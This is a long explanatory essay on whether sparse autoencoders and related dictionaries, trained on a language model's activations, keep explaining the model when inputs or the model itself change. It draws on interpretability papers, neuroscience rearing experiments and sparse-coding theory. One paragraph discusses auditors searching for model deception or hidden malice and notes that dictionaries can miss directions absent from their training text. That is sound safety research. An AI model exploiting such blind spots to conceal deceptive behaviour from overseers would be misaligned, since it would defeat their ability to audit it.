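# Do sparse dictionaries learned on training data still explain a model's behavior when its inputs change?

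## What is a sparse dictionary, and what must it do to explain a model on new inputs?

A sparse dictionary is a tool for reading the internal activity of a neural network. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a vector for every token, called the layer's activation on that token. An activation typically contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell what the model is doing by looking at them. The dictionary is a large set of directions in the space of activations, and adding up a few of them, in the right amounts, can come close to a given activation. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and consists of a direction and the strength at which it is active on an input. If a feature is active only on legal text, a researcher who finds it active learns something about what the model is computing.

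To learn the dictionary's directions, researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the activations and fit the dictionary to them. They then use the dictionary on other inputs, some quite unlike that text. Whether it still explains the model on those inputs depends on what it learned from its training data and on how much we require of an explanation.

### Why not read the neurons?

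A neuron is a single entry of an activation, usually at a point where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. Some neurons in vision models stand for one concept, such as a curve, but this seems to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so anyone who sees it become active learns very little about the input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

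The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than the layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are almost at right angles. Using these extra directions causes interference, where one active concept makes others look slightly active. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial concepts, of differing importance, into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was usually absent, the network stored extra ones in overlapping directions, since concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

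If language models work that way, their natural units are directions, which have to be found. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, gave evidence that finding them is useful. They looked for circuits, small sets of internal components that suffice for a behavior, in a 70-million-parameter model that had to make verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 components, most of them dictionary features, accounted for more than half of the model's performance, whereas it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half.

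That comparison now looks less unfavorable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work counted entries of the output of the MLP (the part of each layer that processes every token on its own), where nothing encourages concepts to line up with single entries. When they instead counted the neurons inside the MLP, right after its nonlinear function, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. With a better method for scoring importance as well, about 200 neurons reproduced Llama 3.1 8B's verb agreement behavior almost perfectly, making the circuit about as compact as those built from dictionary features. Verb agreement is a narrow task, and a compact circuit can still be hard to interpret. But because neurons are the model's own units, a description in terms of all of them leaves nothing out on any input,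 which a learned dictionary can't guarantee.

### The sparse autoencoder

Most researchers learn their dictionaries with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network with one hidden layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the simplest version. Let x be an activation with d entries, and let the dictionary have m features, where m > d. The SAE works as follows.

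1. The encoder computes the strengths of the features, z = ReLU(Wx + b). Each of the m rows of W is a template. The encoder multiplies it with x, adds the corresponding entry of b, and the function ReLU replaces a negative result with zero. A negative entry in b therefore acts as a threshold.
2. The decoder computes the reconstruction Dz. The columns of D are the directions of the dictionary, and Dz adds them up, each in proportion to its strength in z.
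3. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the loss ‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|) small on average over the collected activations.

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The directions need a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. Many versions also add a constant vector to the reconstruction.

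Researchers have scaled this method to millions of features. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features to 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

The loss is an average over the training activations, so learning a feature for a direction that few of them use reduces it only slightly. The loss also has no term for how the model uses the activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues recognized that the features might therefore reflect structure in the training text that plays no part in the model's computation. To check, they tested a feature that is active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. When they subtracted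 the feature from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good causal evidence, but only for a feature they chose because it was easy to analyze, and on text similar to what the dictionary had learned from.

W, b and D stay fixed after training. Each new activation passes once through the encoder and once through the decoder. Sparse coding, an older method from vision research, instead solves a separate optimization problem for each input to find its active features.

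Two methods related to the basic SAE will come up often. A TopK SAE, the kind Gao and colleagues used, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) introduced transcoders to circuit analysis in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output through sparse features, so it describes a step of computation rather than a state, as an SAE does. Both methods still build their result by adding up learned directions.

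### An example in three dimensions

Suppose activations have three entries and the dictionary has two features, one pointing along (1, 0, 0) and the other along (0, 1, 0). The encoder reads off the first two entries. For the activation (2, 1, 0), the strengths are 2 and 1, and the reconstruction is exact.

An input of a new kind has the activation (2, 1, 2). The encoder again returns 2 and 1, so the reconstruction is (2, 1, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 2). The squared length of the activation is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, of which the reconstruction captures 5, so the dictionary explains 5/9, or about 56%. The features describe the first two directions correctly, but their values are the same as before, so someone who looks only at the features cannot tell the two inputs apart. Missing the third entry is harmless if later layers ignore it. But if later layers make the model refuse a request whenever the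 third entry exceeds 1, the dictionary leaves out the cause of the refusal.

A dictionary that lacks a direction can also report a feature that isn't in the input, which is worse than omitting one that is. Suppose the dictionary has a third feature, which researchers have labeled "legal citations", pointing along (0, 0.6, 0.8), and that the encoder subtracts a threshold of 1.2 before it reports this feature. These weights are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. On (2, 1, 0) the template gives 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the feature stays off. On (2, 1, 2) it gives 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so the feature comes on at strength 1, even though the input contains no legal citations. It is active because its direction overlaps with the one the dictionary lacks, which is the interference that Elhage and colleagues described. The reconstruction is now (2, 1.6, 0.8), and the squared error falls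 from 4 to 1.8, so the explained share rises from 56% to 80%. The usual measure therefore improves even though the dictionary's account of the input, which was only incomplete before, is now false. A dictionary with thousands of overlapping features has many more ways to spread what it cannot represent across unrelated features.

The example contains four failures that are easy to confuse. The dictionary fails to reconstruct the activation, and it lacks the concept along the third direction. The legal feature fails as a detector because it is active where there is no legal text, and citing it as the reason for the refusal gives a wrong causal explanation. None of these failures implies the others. For instance, the first feature is still a good detector on the shifted input, even though the reconstruction is bad.

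### Faithfulness, completeness and their measures

An explanation is faithful to the degree that its features are the ones that cause the model's output. A dictionary is complete to the degree that it captures the parts of the activation that affect the output. The two-feature dictionary in the example was incomplete, and the false legal feature also made the explanation unfaithful.

Research on circuits defines faithfulness and completeness with formulas that differ a little from the usage here. Marks and colleagues measure the behavior with a number m, such as the difference in log probability between "are" and "is". They keep the components of a circuit C as they are, set all others to their average values, and call the resulting value of m m(C). The circuit's faithfulness is (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)), where M is the whole model and ∅ is the empty circuit. A perfect circuit scores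 1. For completeness, they compute the same ratio for everything outside the circuit, where the ideal score is 0 because nothing that matters to the behavior should remain.

Marks and colleagues let a circuit include the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activations that the dictionary could not describe. This error held 1–15% of the variance of their activations. A circuit can therefore score well on both counts even if the dictionary misses something the circuit needs. This happened in their experiments, where the model's performance broke down when they removed the errors in the main stream of activations between layers.

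In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) test whether a dictionary's reconstruction is sufficient and necessary for the model to do its task. To test sufficiency, they replace the activation with the reconstruction and check whether the model can still do the task. To test necessity, they replace the reconstruction with its average and leave the error in place. If the model still does the task, it must be using what the dictionary left out. The two-feature dictionary in the example above fails both tests. The model stops refusing when given the reconstruction (2, 1, 0), and it still refuses when given the error plus the average reconstruction, whose third entry is zero.

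Makelov and colleagues also found that a dictionary can be incomplete even when the inputs haven't changed. They trained SAEs on the same task they tested them on, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". When two attributes of the sentence both mattered, the SAEs tended to learn only the one with the slightly larger magnitude. A dictionary's size also affects what it misses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some of them captured information the smaller ones had missed. So what a dictionary misses on new inputs is hard to interpret without knowing how much it missed on the old ones.

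Most experiments rely on simpler metrics. One is L0, the number of features active on an input, which measures sparsity. Comparisons of accuracy are fair only at similar L0, because more active features make reconstruction easier.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It is much like the 5/9 above, but calculated after subtracting the average activation. It is easy to compute, but also easy to over-trust. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial activations from known features, and three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance while recovering only 7–9% of those features. On real activations, they compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activity patterns were held to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and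 0.73 for editing the model's behavior, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the trained SAEs.

Added loss measures the model's behavior more directly. It is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activation. The choice of scale can make a dictionary look much better. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary preserved 98.2% of the model's performance on the common scale, which compares the added loss with the loss added by setting the activation to zero. But with the same substitution, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Added loss is also an average, so a dictionary could do very well on ordinary text and still miss a behavior that occurs once in a million tokens.

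Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn this kind of measurement into a guarantee. They first record which features appear in a calibration sample. They then bound the model's expected loss using three main parts: the loss when the model runs on reconstructions from those features alone, the gap that reconstruction causes, and a term for the chance that a new input needs a feature outside the recorded set. They certify what they call predictive faithfulness, which leaves open whether any single feature matches its label or causes anything. The guarantee covers new samples from the same distribution as the test data. If the distribution shifts, the guarantee no longer holds and one has to measure again.

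Researchers test the features an explanation names by removing the most important ones and measuring how much the output changes. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses two such scores. Normalized comprehensiveness (nComp) is the drop in the model's score for its output token after removing the top 32 features, and nAOPC averages the drop over several numbers of removed features. If the explanation is faithful, the drop should be large. In the three-feature example, subtracting all the active features from (2, 1, 2) leaves (0, −0.6, 1.2), and the model still refuses, so the test would reveal the error. However, removing features can produce activations that the model never computes on any real input, and these may cause part of the drop.

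All these measures are proxies, because the true features of a language model are unknown. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six benchmarks from a standard suite and found that on two of them, at some settings, SAEs scored lower the longer they trained. Scores on one of those two varied by 23% between repeated runs on the same SAE at one common setting. Scores on the best of the six, which combined 113 datasets, varied by only 0.2%, but even these did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. A small drop in a benchmark score on shifted inputs may therefore be only noise.

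### What counts as a new input

Much of the interest in dictionaries comes from AI safety. An auditor who examines a model for deception or hidden malice wants to find behavior that nobody has described in advance. If the auditor had labeled examples of that behavior, they might find it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from activations. Marks and colleagues stress that such supervised methods assume the researcher already knows what to look for, while a dictionary needs no labels. But the dictionary still needs training text in which the relevant directions were active, and a model may behave badly only in circumstances that this text never showed. The auditor would then miss those directions, like someone who reads only "2 and 1" from the activation (2, 1, 2).

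Bricken and colleagues thought a description of when a feature is active should make sense on diverse data, including examples from outside the training distribution. Machine learning researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of shift away from that distribution: covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur, and semantic shift, which *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines as a change in how labels depend on inputs. A dictionary has no labels, so it is more useful here to sort deployment shifts by what changes in the activations.

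The simplest case is a new kind of input. Lim and colleagues test dictionaries on web text from after the model's training cutoff, on financial filings, and on prompts designed to induce false statements. Such inputs may involve directions that the dictionary lacks, as in the three-dimensional example.

Other inputs contain only familiar concepts, but in combinations that were rare or absent in the training text. The dictionary may hold every direction it needs for these inputs, but the encoder can still pick the wrong ones. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines features that are active for a noun but turn off when the prompt adds adjectives that fit it, even though the thing the noun names is still there. Some loss of this sort is unavoidable in a TopK SAE because only k features can be active at once, so a feature that turns on for the adjective must replace another.

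Finally, the model can change while the text stays the same. Developers routinely fine-tune models by training them further on narrower data, after which the same sentence produces different activations. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a method for preventing harmful behavior from emerging during fine-tuning, trains its SAE on a reference model and keeps the SAE frozen throughout. The method doesn't directly use reconstruction quality, so someone would have to measure separately for a growing mismatch between the old dictionary and the new model.

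## How do learned codes in vision and hearing depend on what was seen or heard?

Neuroscientists were fitting sparse dictionaries to images and sounds long before anyone fitted one to a language model. They had good reason to vary the training data, because experience shapes the brain's visual code and they could test a theory of that code on animals raised in unusual visual surroundings. The results are direct evidence of how closely a learned dictionary depends on its training data, but only indirect evidence of how well an existing dictionary explains new data.

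### Sparse coding of natural images

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons, called simple cells, respond to an edge or bar at a particular place, angle and width. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the view that affects it and the pattern there that it responds to most strongly. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether a method that only looks for a sparse description of images, and uses no information about the brain, would produce such receptive fields.

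They treated a small patch of an image, I, as a sum of patterns, I = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …. The patterns φᵢ are the directions of the dictionary and the numbers aᵢ are their strengths. Learning minimizes

‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ),

where σ is a scaling constant and S is a function that makes many moderate strengths cost more than a few large ones. One version of S that they tried was the absolute value, which gives essentially the loss of the basic SAE.

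Unlike an SAE, the method has no encoder and solves for the strengths separately for each patch. A pattern's strength rises with its match to the patch and falls with its overlap with other patterns already active. The sparsity penalty also lowers each strength, and the method adjusts the strengths until these effects balance. If two patterns overlap, it tends to keep the one that describes the patch better, whereas an encoder that scores each pattern separately may activate both. Once the strengths have settled, the method adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error.

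Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten landscape photographs from the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the patterns had become short oriented stripes, each confined to one part of the patch and a limited range of widths. They looked much like the receptive fields of simple cells, but were on average less elongated (1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2) and covered a narrower range of stripe frequencies (1.1 octaves, or doublings, compared with about 1.5).

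They also trained the same method on artificial images, and it learned the components of those images. It learned single pixels from images composed of a few bright pixels, gratings from images composed of gratings that filled the whole patch, and small stripes from images composed of small overlapping stripes. The oriented edges in the main experiment therefore came from the photographs. The artificial images were easy cases, however, because they were constructed as sums of sparse components, which the method is designed to find. The method is guaranteed to succeed only under certain mathematical conditions.

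A change in the data changes a learned code only if it alters statistics to which the training objective is sensitive. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which the data vary most and uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Olshausen and Field point out that it yields identical-looking patterns for natural images and for images with the same frequencies but scrambled phases. Scrambling the phases destroys the edges but preserves the pairwise correlations.

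### Kittens raised on stripes

The match with simple cells in ordinary animals is weak evidence that experience shapes the code, since evolution could have produced the same receptive fields without any learning. To separate the effects of experience and evolution, physiologists changed what kittens saw. *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* (Blakemore and Cooper, 1970) starts from an experiment in which Hirsch and Spinelli raised kittens with one eye viewing vertical stripes and the other viewing horizontal ones. Of the 21 neurons they found with elongated receptive fields, all responded to one eye only, and all but one closely matched the orientation of the stripes that eye had seen.

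Blakemore and Cooper raised two kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a cylinder painted with stripes of a single orientation. *Environmental Modification of the Visual Cortex and the Neural Basis of Learning* (Blakemore and Mitchell, 1973) reports that after almost 300 hours of stripes over five months, the kittens had no cortical neurons that responded to the perpendicular orientation, and almost all their neurons preferred orientations within 45 degrees of the one they had seen. The deficit also affected behavior. When a kitten raised with vertical stripes and another with horizontal ones first entered an ordinary room, each would play with a stick only if someone held it at the familiar angle.

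Blakemore and Mitchell argue that experience had retuned the missing neurons, because the cortex contained no silent regions and no signs of degeneration. Other physiologists have argued that neurons tuned to unseen orientations respond less, while the remaining neurons keep their original preferences, and this view later gained support. If it is correct, experience prunes an inborn dictionary, whereas Olshausen and Field's method builds one from random starting values.

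### Simulating six kinds of abnormal rearing

If sparse coding explains how experience shapes the primary visual cortex (V1), a sparse coding model trained on what a kitten raised among stripes saw should develop receptive fields like that kitten's. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013) tested this prediction in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* for six abnormal rearing conditions that other groups had studied in cats.

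They began with 18 stereo photographs of natural scenes, each taken with two lenses about as far apart as human eyes. For each condition, they cut 100,000 pairs of patches from these photographs, one patch per eye, and altered them to mimic what the animals had seen. They then learned filters, the model's counterpart of receptive fields, from scratch 25 times per condition.

The study used three algorithms to check that the results did not depend on any one of them. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds filters whose responses are as statistically independent as possible. K-means clustering groups the patches and uses the center of each group as a filter. The product of experts is a probability model that multiplies one factor per filter, and each factor is largest for images to which its filter barely responds. The table gives the results for the product of experts. A monocular cell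 or filter responds to only one eye, and a binocular one responds to both.

| Rearing | Findings in cats | How Hunt and colleagues altered the patches | Learned filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe: both eyes see mainly one orientation | Too many cells prefer that orientation; most later studies agree on this but differ widely on the size | Blurred away other orientations, but left 10% of patches normal | Too many filters for the seen orientation, with sharper tuning; more binocular filters |
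| Orthogonal: one eye sees horizontal lines, the other vertical | Each eye's cells prefer what it saw; 25–35% of cells binocular in one study, against 85% normally | Blurred each eye's patch along a different axis, but left 10% normal | Each eye's filters prefer what it saw; 31% monocular, against 17% normally |
| Monocular: one eye closed | Almost no response to the closed eye (1 of 84 cells in an early study) | Blurred one eye's patch until almost no contrast remained | No filter responds more strongly to the closed eye |
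| Alternating: the eyes closed in turn | 91% of cells monocular in one study, 55% in another | Switched the blurred eye from patch to patch | 89% monocular, evenly split between the eyes |
| Partial: one eye closed for most of the day | Normal acuity in each eye with about 30% binocular experience, but poor depth perception | Mixed normal patches with patches for one closed eye | Marked recovery with 10% normal patches, equal shares with 40%; fewer strongly binocular filters than normal |
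| Strabismic: the eyes point in different directions | About 80% of cells monocular; all orientations present | Chose each eye's patch independently | Only 2% in the most binocular class; all orientations present |

Hunt and colleagues describe the match as highly faithful in every condition. That is fair for the direction of the changes, since a single principle, with no adjustment for the type of deprivation, roughly reproduces six different outcomes, and the three algorithms mostly agree.

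It is harder to say whether the models match the size of the changes in animals, because the animal results vary widely. After stripe rearing, an optical imaging study found about 60% more cortex devoted to the seen orientation, another group found three to six times as much, and one early study found no effect. Hunt and colleagues also report that the effect in their models depends on how strongly they blur the patches, so the models can to some extent be adjusted to fit different animal results. In orthogonal rearing, the models' shift towards monocular filters was clearly weaker than the shift in the cats.

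The 10% of normal patches in the training data is a more serious concern. Without them, the oriented filters in the stripe and orthogonal conditions largely collapse. Hunt and colleagues trace this mainly to a preprocessing step, which reduces each pair of patches to its 150 main components. They suggest that the normal patches might stand in for structure that the cortex has before the eyes open, but concede that this needs more work. A skeptic could reply that the models need normal patches to match the results from animals that saw only stripes.

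Partial deprivation shows that a small share of the data can have a large effect on the code. When only 10% of the patches were normal, the closed eye regained many filters. Hunt and colleagues suggest that the sparsity objective penalizes the use of unsuitable filters for those patches so heavily that learning suitable ones improves the objective overall. ICA recovered much less. It had half as many filters, so it may have used them to represent the majority of the data.

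Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* that sparse coding, like an SAE, is biased towards common inputs, and that a larger dictionary has more room for rare ones. But 10% is still a large share, so we can infer little from it about a concept that occurs once in a million tokens.

An input's effect on the learned filters also depends on more than how often it occurs. Hunt and colleagues mixed natural patches with sparse noise, in which most pixels are near zero and a few are very large. With equal parts of each, the filters shrank to small groups of pixels, and a trace of this remained even when 90% of the patches were natural. Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance had much less influence. They propose testing the models by raising animals on sparse noise, which the models predict would produce receptive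 fields unlike any that result from normal rearing.

### Sounds, languages and underwater images

Efficient codes for sound also depend on the input, even without sensory deprivation. *Learning Efficient Auditory Codes Using Spikes Predicts Cochlear Filters* (Smith and Lewicki, 2004) builds on Lewicki's earlier finding that an efficient code for natural sounds has many of the filtering properties of the cochlea, the inner-ear organ that splits sound into frequencies. A code fitted to animal calls resembles a Fourier transform, in which every filter picks out one frequency over the whole stretch of sound. A code fitted to environmental noises resembles a wavelet transform, in which high-frequency filters are brief and low-frequency filters are long. The filters' widths scale with frequency as they do in the auditory nerve only when the code is fitted to both classes of sound combined.

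Animal calls are often sustained tones, while the snap of a twig is brief, so it makes sense that they require different filters. A change of language seems to matter much less to a code built from short stretches of sound, even though it is a huge change to a listener. Lewicki's analysis of speech had used only American English, and Stilp and Assgari (2015) repeated it for languages from around the world. The filters they learned generally aligned with the tuning of the auditory nerve, as the English ones had.

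Images taken underwater may be another such case. Nian, Liu and He (2013), in *An Early Underwater Artificial Vision Model in Ocean Investigations*, applied ICA to pictures from autonomous underwater vehicles. Such pictures are hazy and low in contrast, yet the filters were localized, oriented stripes, much like those learned on land. This is suggestive at most, because they used an enhancement method that corrects contrast and sharpens edges, which removes part of the difference between the two environments. They also did not set out to compare their filters with ones from land images.

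So how large a shift seems to a person is a poor guide to how much a learned code will change. This is also true of text. Whether legal filings differ from web pages in a way that affects a dictionary depends on the activations they produce, which a reader cannot see.

### Structure that does not come from the data

Some of the brain's code exists before the animal sees anything. *Innate and environmental factors in the development of the kitten* reports on 771 neurons in 25 kittens, some raised normally and others in the dark, with diffusing covers over their eyes, or in altered surroundings. Without patterned vision, most neurons had little or no preference for orientation. But some were selective for orientation, especially in kittens under three weeks old. These neurons were more broadly tuned than those of adults and were heavily dominated by one eye.

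This inborn structure is evidence against the view that the codes are entirely learned, though perhaps weaker evidence than it seems. Before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina, and Hunt and colleagues note that these waves statistically resemble natural images. Part of the inborn structure could therefore come from training data that the animal generates itself. Their models leave this activity out, and they acknowledge that the models emphasize learning at the expense of inborn structure.

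The learned filters also differ from measured cells in several ways, which Hunter and Hibbard (2016) describe in *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*. ICA filters respond to a narrower range of orientations and frequencies than real simple cells, and too many of them prefer a pattern that is bright in one eye and dark in the other. They also tend to prefer offsets between the two eyes' images that are close to whole or half multiples of the filter's wavelength, which nobody has found in mammals. Hunter and Hibbard then tried a richer method, which learns pairs of filters and pools their responses, on 500,000 pairs of patches, but it still failed to cover the range of depths that real cells do.

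Better models can close some of these gaps. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, built a network of simulated spiking neurons in which each connection changes using only locally available information. Trained on natural images, the network predicted the full diversity of simple-cell receptive field shapes. This supports sparse coding as a theory of V1, but it also means that the details of a model affect what it learns from the same images.

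*Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke, 2013) compared two models that differed only in how parts of an image combine. One model adds overlapping parts together, while the other has the part in front hide the part behind it, as happens in real scenes. Both learned many striped filters, but their filters and codes differed significantly, and the model with occlusion used a much sparser code. SAEs assume that features add up. If a language model combines some of its concepts in another way, the dictionary will reflect that mistaken assumption as well as the training text.

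### Fixed features put to different uses

A neuron may also respond differently in a new situation even though the code's features haven't changed. Młynarski and Tkačik (2022), in *Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation*, model attention this way. They start with 512 sparse features learned from natural images and never relearn them. What changes is a threshold for each feature, below which its neuron stays silent. At every moment, feedback sets the thresholds to minimize the expected value of

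error in the task + ψ × total neural activity,

where ψ is the price of activity. The tasks were to tell whether a particular object (a tree) is in the scene, to follow a moving cross, and to judge whether an image is mainly horizontal or vertical.

Adapting the thresholds cut total activity sharply, sometimes by more than 90%, while average error in the tasks stayed comparable. Images decoded from the remaining activity are poor. When the task is to follow the cross, for instance, the code discards most of the image outside the region where the cross should appear next. Here too, poor reconstruction did not mean poor task performance, so judging the code by reconstruction alone would have been misleading. The same picture can also produce different activity depending on what the observer expects, so a change in activity does not prove that the features have changed.

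Młynarski and Tkačik found qualitative similarities between their model and recordings from V1. This supports adaptive thresholds, but it can't show that the features in a real cortex stay fixed, because they built the model with fixed features. An SAE's thresholds don't change after training unless someone adapts them.

### How far does the analogy go?

Together, the simulations are strong evidence that a sparse dictionary depends on its training data, at least where the data differ in ways that affect its objective. Findings from young animals are harder to apply to deployed SAEs, because a young brain keeps learning when its inputs change, whereas a frozen SAE does not. In *Reversal of the Physiological Effects of Monocular Deprivation*, Movshon (1976) kept one eye of 23 kittens closed until they were four to seven weeks old, then opened it and closed the other for between 3 and 63 days.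 In control kittens examined at the time of the switch, the deprived eye could influence few neurons. Switching the closed eye reversed the effects of the earlier deprivation.

A better comparison is with older cats in a study by Blake and Hirsch, which Hunt and colleagues describe. The cats' eyes had been closed in turn during the critical period, the early stage of life when experience shapes V1 most strongly. Even after a further year of normal vision, they had almost no binocular neurons. Each eye had normal acuity, so testing one eye at a time would have revealed no problem, but their depth perception was defective. Depth perception depends on correlated input from the two eyes, which the cats had lacked early in life.

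Even this evidence is about behavior and neurons, not about how much of a new image an old dictionary can explain. Hunt and colleagues learned new filters for every rearing condition and compared them with cells. They did not freeze the filters from stripe rearing and measure their reconstruction error on ordinary scenes, which is the kind of test we need for SAEs. They could also check their filters against neurons that physiologists had recorded, whereas nobody has a list of a language model's true features.

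Such a test might show a mismatch between dictionary and input as a higher L0 if the number of active features can grow, or as a larger reconstruction error if it can't. For example, Olshausen and Field's method learned a dictionary of single pixels from their artificial images. That dictionary can exactly reproduce an image of one evenly bright line, eight pixels long, but only with eight active features. A dictionary learned from lines would need one. If at most two features may be active, as in a TopK SAE with k = 2, the pixel dictionary captures 2/8, or 25%, of the sum of the image's squared pixel values. In both cases, no single feature in the pixel dictionary represents the line.

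## When does theory guarantee that a learned dictionary will work on new data?

A dictionary of single pixels describes lines badly because it contains the wrong directions. Signal processing researchers have proved theorems about when a dictionary will contain the right ones. They separate the problem of finding an activation's active features, given the dictionary, from the problem of learning the dictionary from examples. Guarantees for finding features can still hold when the inputs change, but guarantees for learning the dictionary depend on what the training data contained.

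### Finding the active features when the dictionary is known

Let D be a dictionary of m directions in a space of d dimensions, with m larger than d. Infinitely many sets of strengths z then give the same activation Dz, so we can't determine which features are active from the activation alone. Sparsity can remove this ambiguity. Assume that at most k features are active on any input. If two different sets of strengths, z and z′, give the same activation, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, and D maps it to zero. That is possible only if some set of at most 2k directions is linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The spark condition requires that no such set exists, so an activation has at most one description with k or fewer active features.

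Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Any two of them are independent, so the condition holds for k = 1. It fails for k = 2, since three directions in a plane are always dependent. For example, the activation (1.6, 0.8) is the sum of the first and third directions, but it is also 1.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Both descriptions are exact and equally sparse, but they use different features.

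As Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, point out, almost every dictionary satisfies the spark condition once d is at least 2k. Real activations never fit a dictionary exactly, however, so it isn't enough for directions to be barely independent. Two directions 10 degrees apart are independent, but the activations they produce at strength 1 differ by a squared distance of only 0.03, and a little noise could make one pass for the other. The restricted isometry property rules this out. It requires that

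(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k nonzero entries, where δ is a constant below 1. Different sparse sets of strengths then give clearly different activations. If δ is small enough, there are also practical ways to find the right set. Basis pursuit, for instance, looks for the strengths with the smallest total absolute value that reproduce the activation.

Both conditions depend only on the dictionary and hold for every combination of k features, including combinations never observed. Someone with the right dictionary can therefore decode unfamiliar combinations as reliably as familiar ones. The guarantee no longer applies if an input activates more than k features or requires a direction missing from the dictionary.

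### How many dimensions are enough?

If the directions are random, the restricted isometry property holds with high probability once the number of dimensions d is at least C k ln(m/k), where C is a constant. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a model with a million concepts (m), 100 of them active at once (k). Without the constant, the formula gives 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920 dimensions.

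That count is for nonlinear methods such as basis pursuit, which weigh the candidate features against each other. A linear readout computes each concept's strength as a single weighted sum of the activation's entries, so it cannot remove interference from the other 99 active concepts. It needs on the order of (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) dimensions, or about 20,000 here. Many language models have activations with 4,096 entries, which is between the two counts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that a model can store concepts as directions even though no linear probe can reliably read them back.

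The distinction between storing and reading is sound, but the numbers depend on constants that the formulas omit. A constant of 5 in the first formula would raise its result from about 920 to 4,600, and a constant of 1/5 in the second would lower its result from about 20,000 to 4,000. Either change would move the result to the other side of 4,096. A model's directions are also learned rather than random.

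### Learning the dictionary from data

Interpretability researchers have to learn the dictionary from data. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the data can determine the dictionary, except for the order and scale of its features. The scale can't be determined because doubling a direction and halving its strength leaves every sample unchanged. Suppose every sample is exactly Dz, where z has at most k active features and D satisfies the spark condition. Given enough varied samples, any dictionary of m directions that reproduces all of them with at most k active features each must be D, up to order and scale, regardless of which algorithm found it.

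"Varied" here refers to which features are active together, and the proof shows why that matters. For k = 2, samples with the same two active features span a plane. A rival dictionary has only finitely many pairs of features, so with enough of these samples, one of its pairs must span the same plane. This doesn't determine the two directions, because many other pairs span that plane. But direction 1 lies in both the plane it forms with direction 2 and the plane it forms with direction 3, and these planes meet only along direction 1. If features 1 and 2 always occurred together, the data would contain only their shared plane, and more data of the same kind wouldn't determine their individual directions.

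Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires a lot of data. One version requires k + 1 random samples from every possible combination of k features, and a dictionary of 4,096 features with 40 active has more than 10⁹⁶ such combinations.

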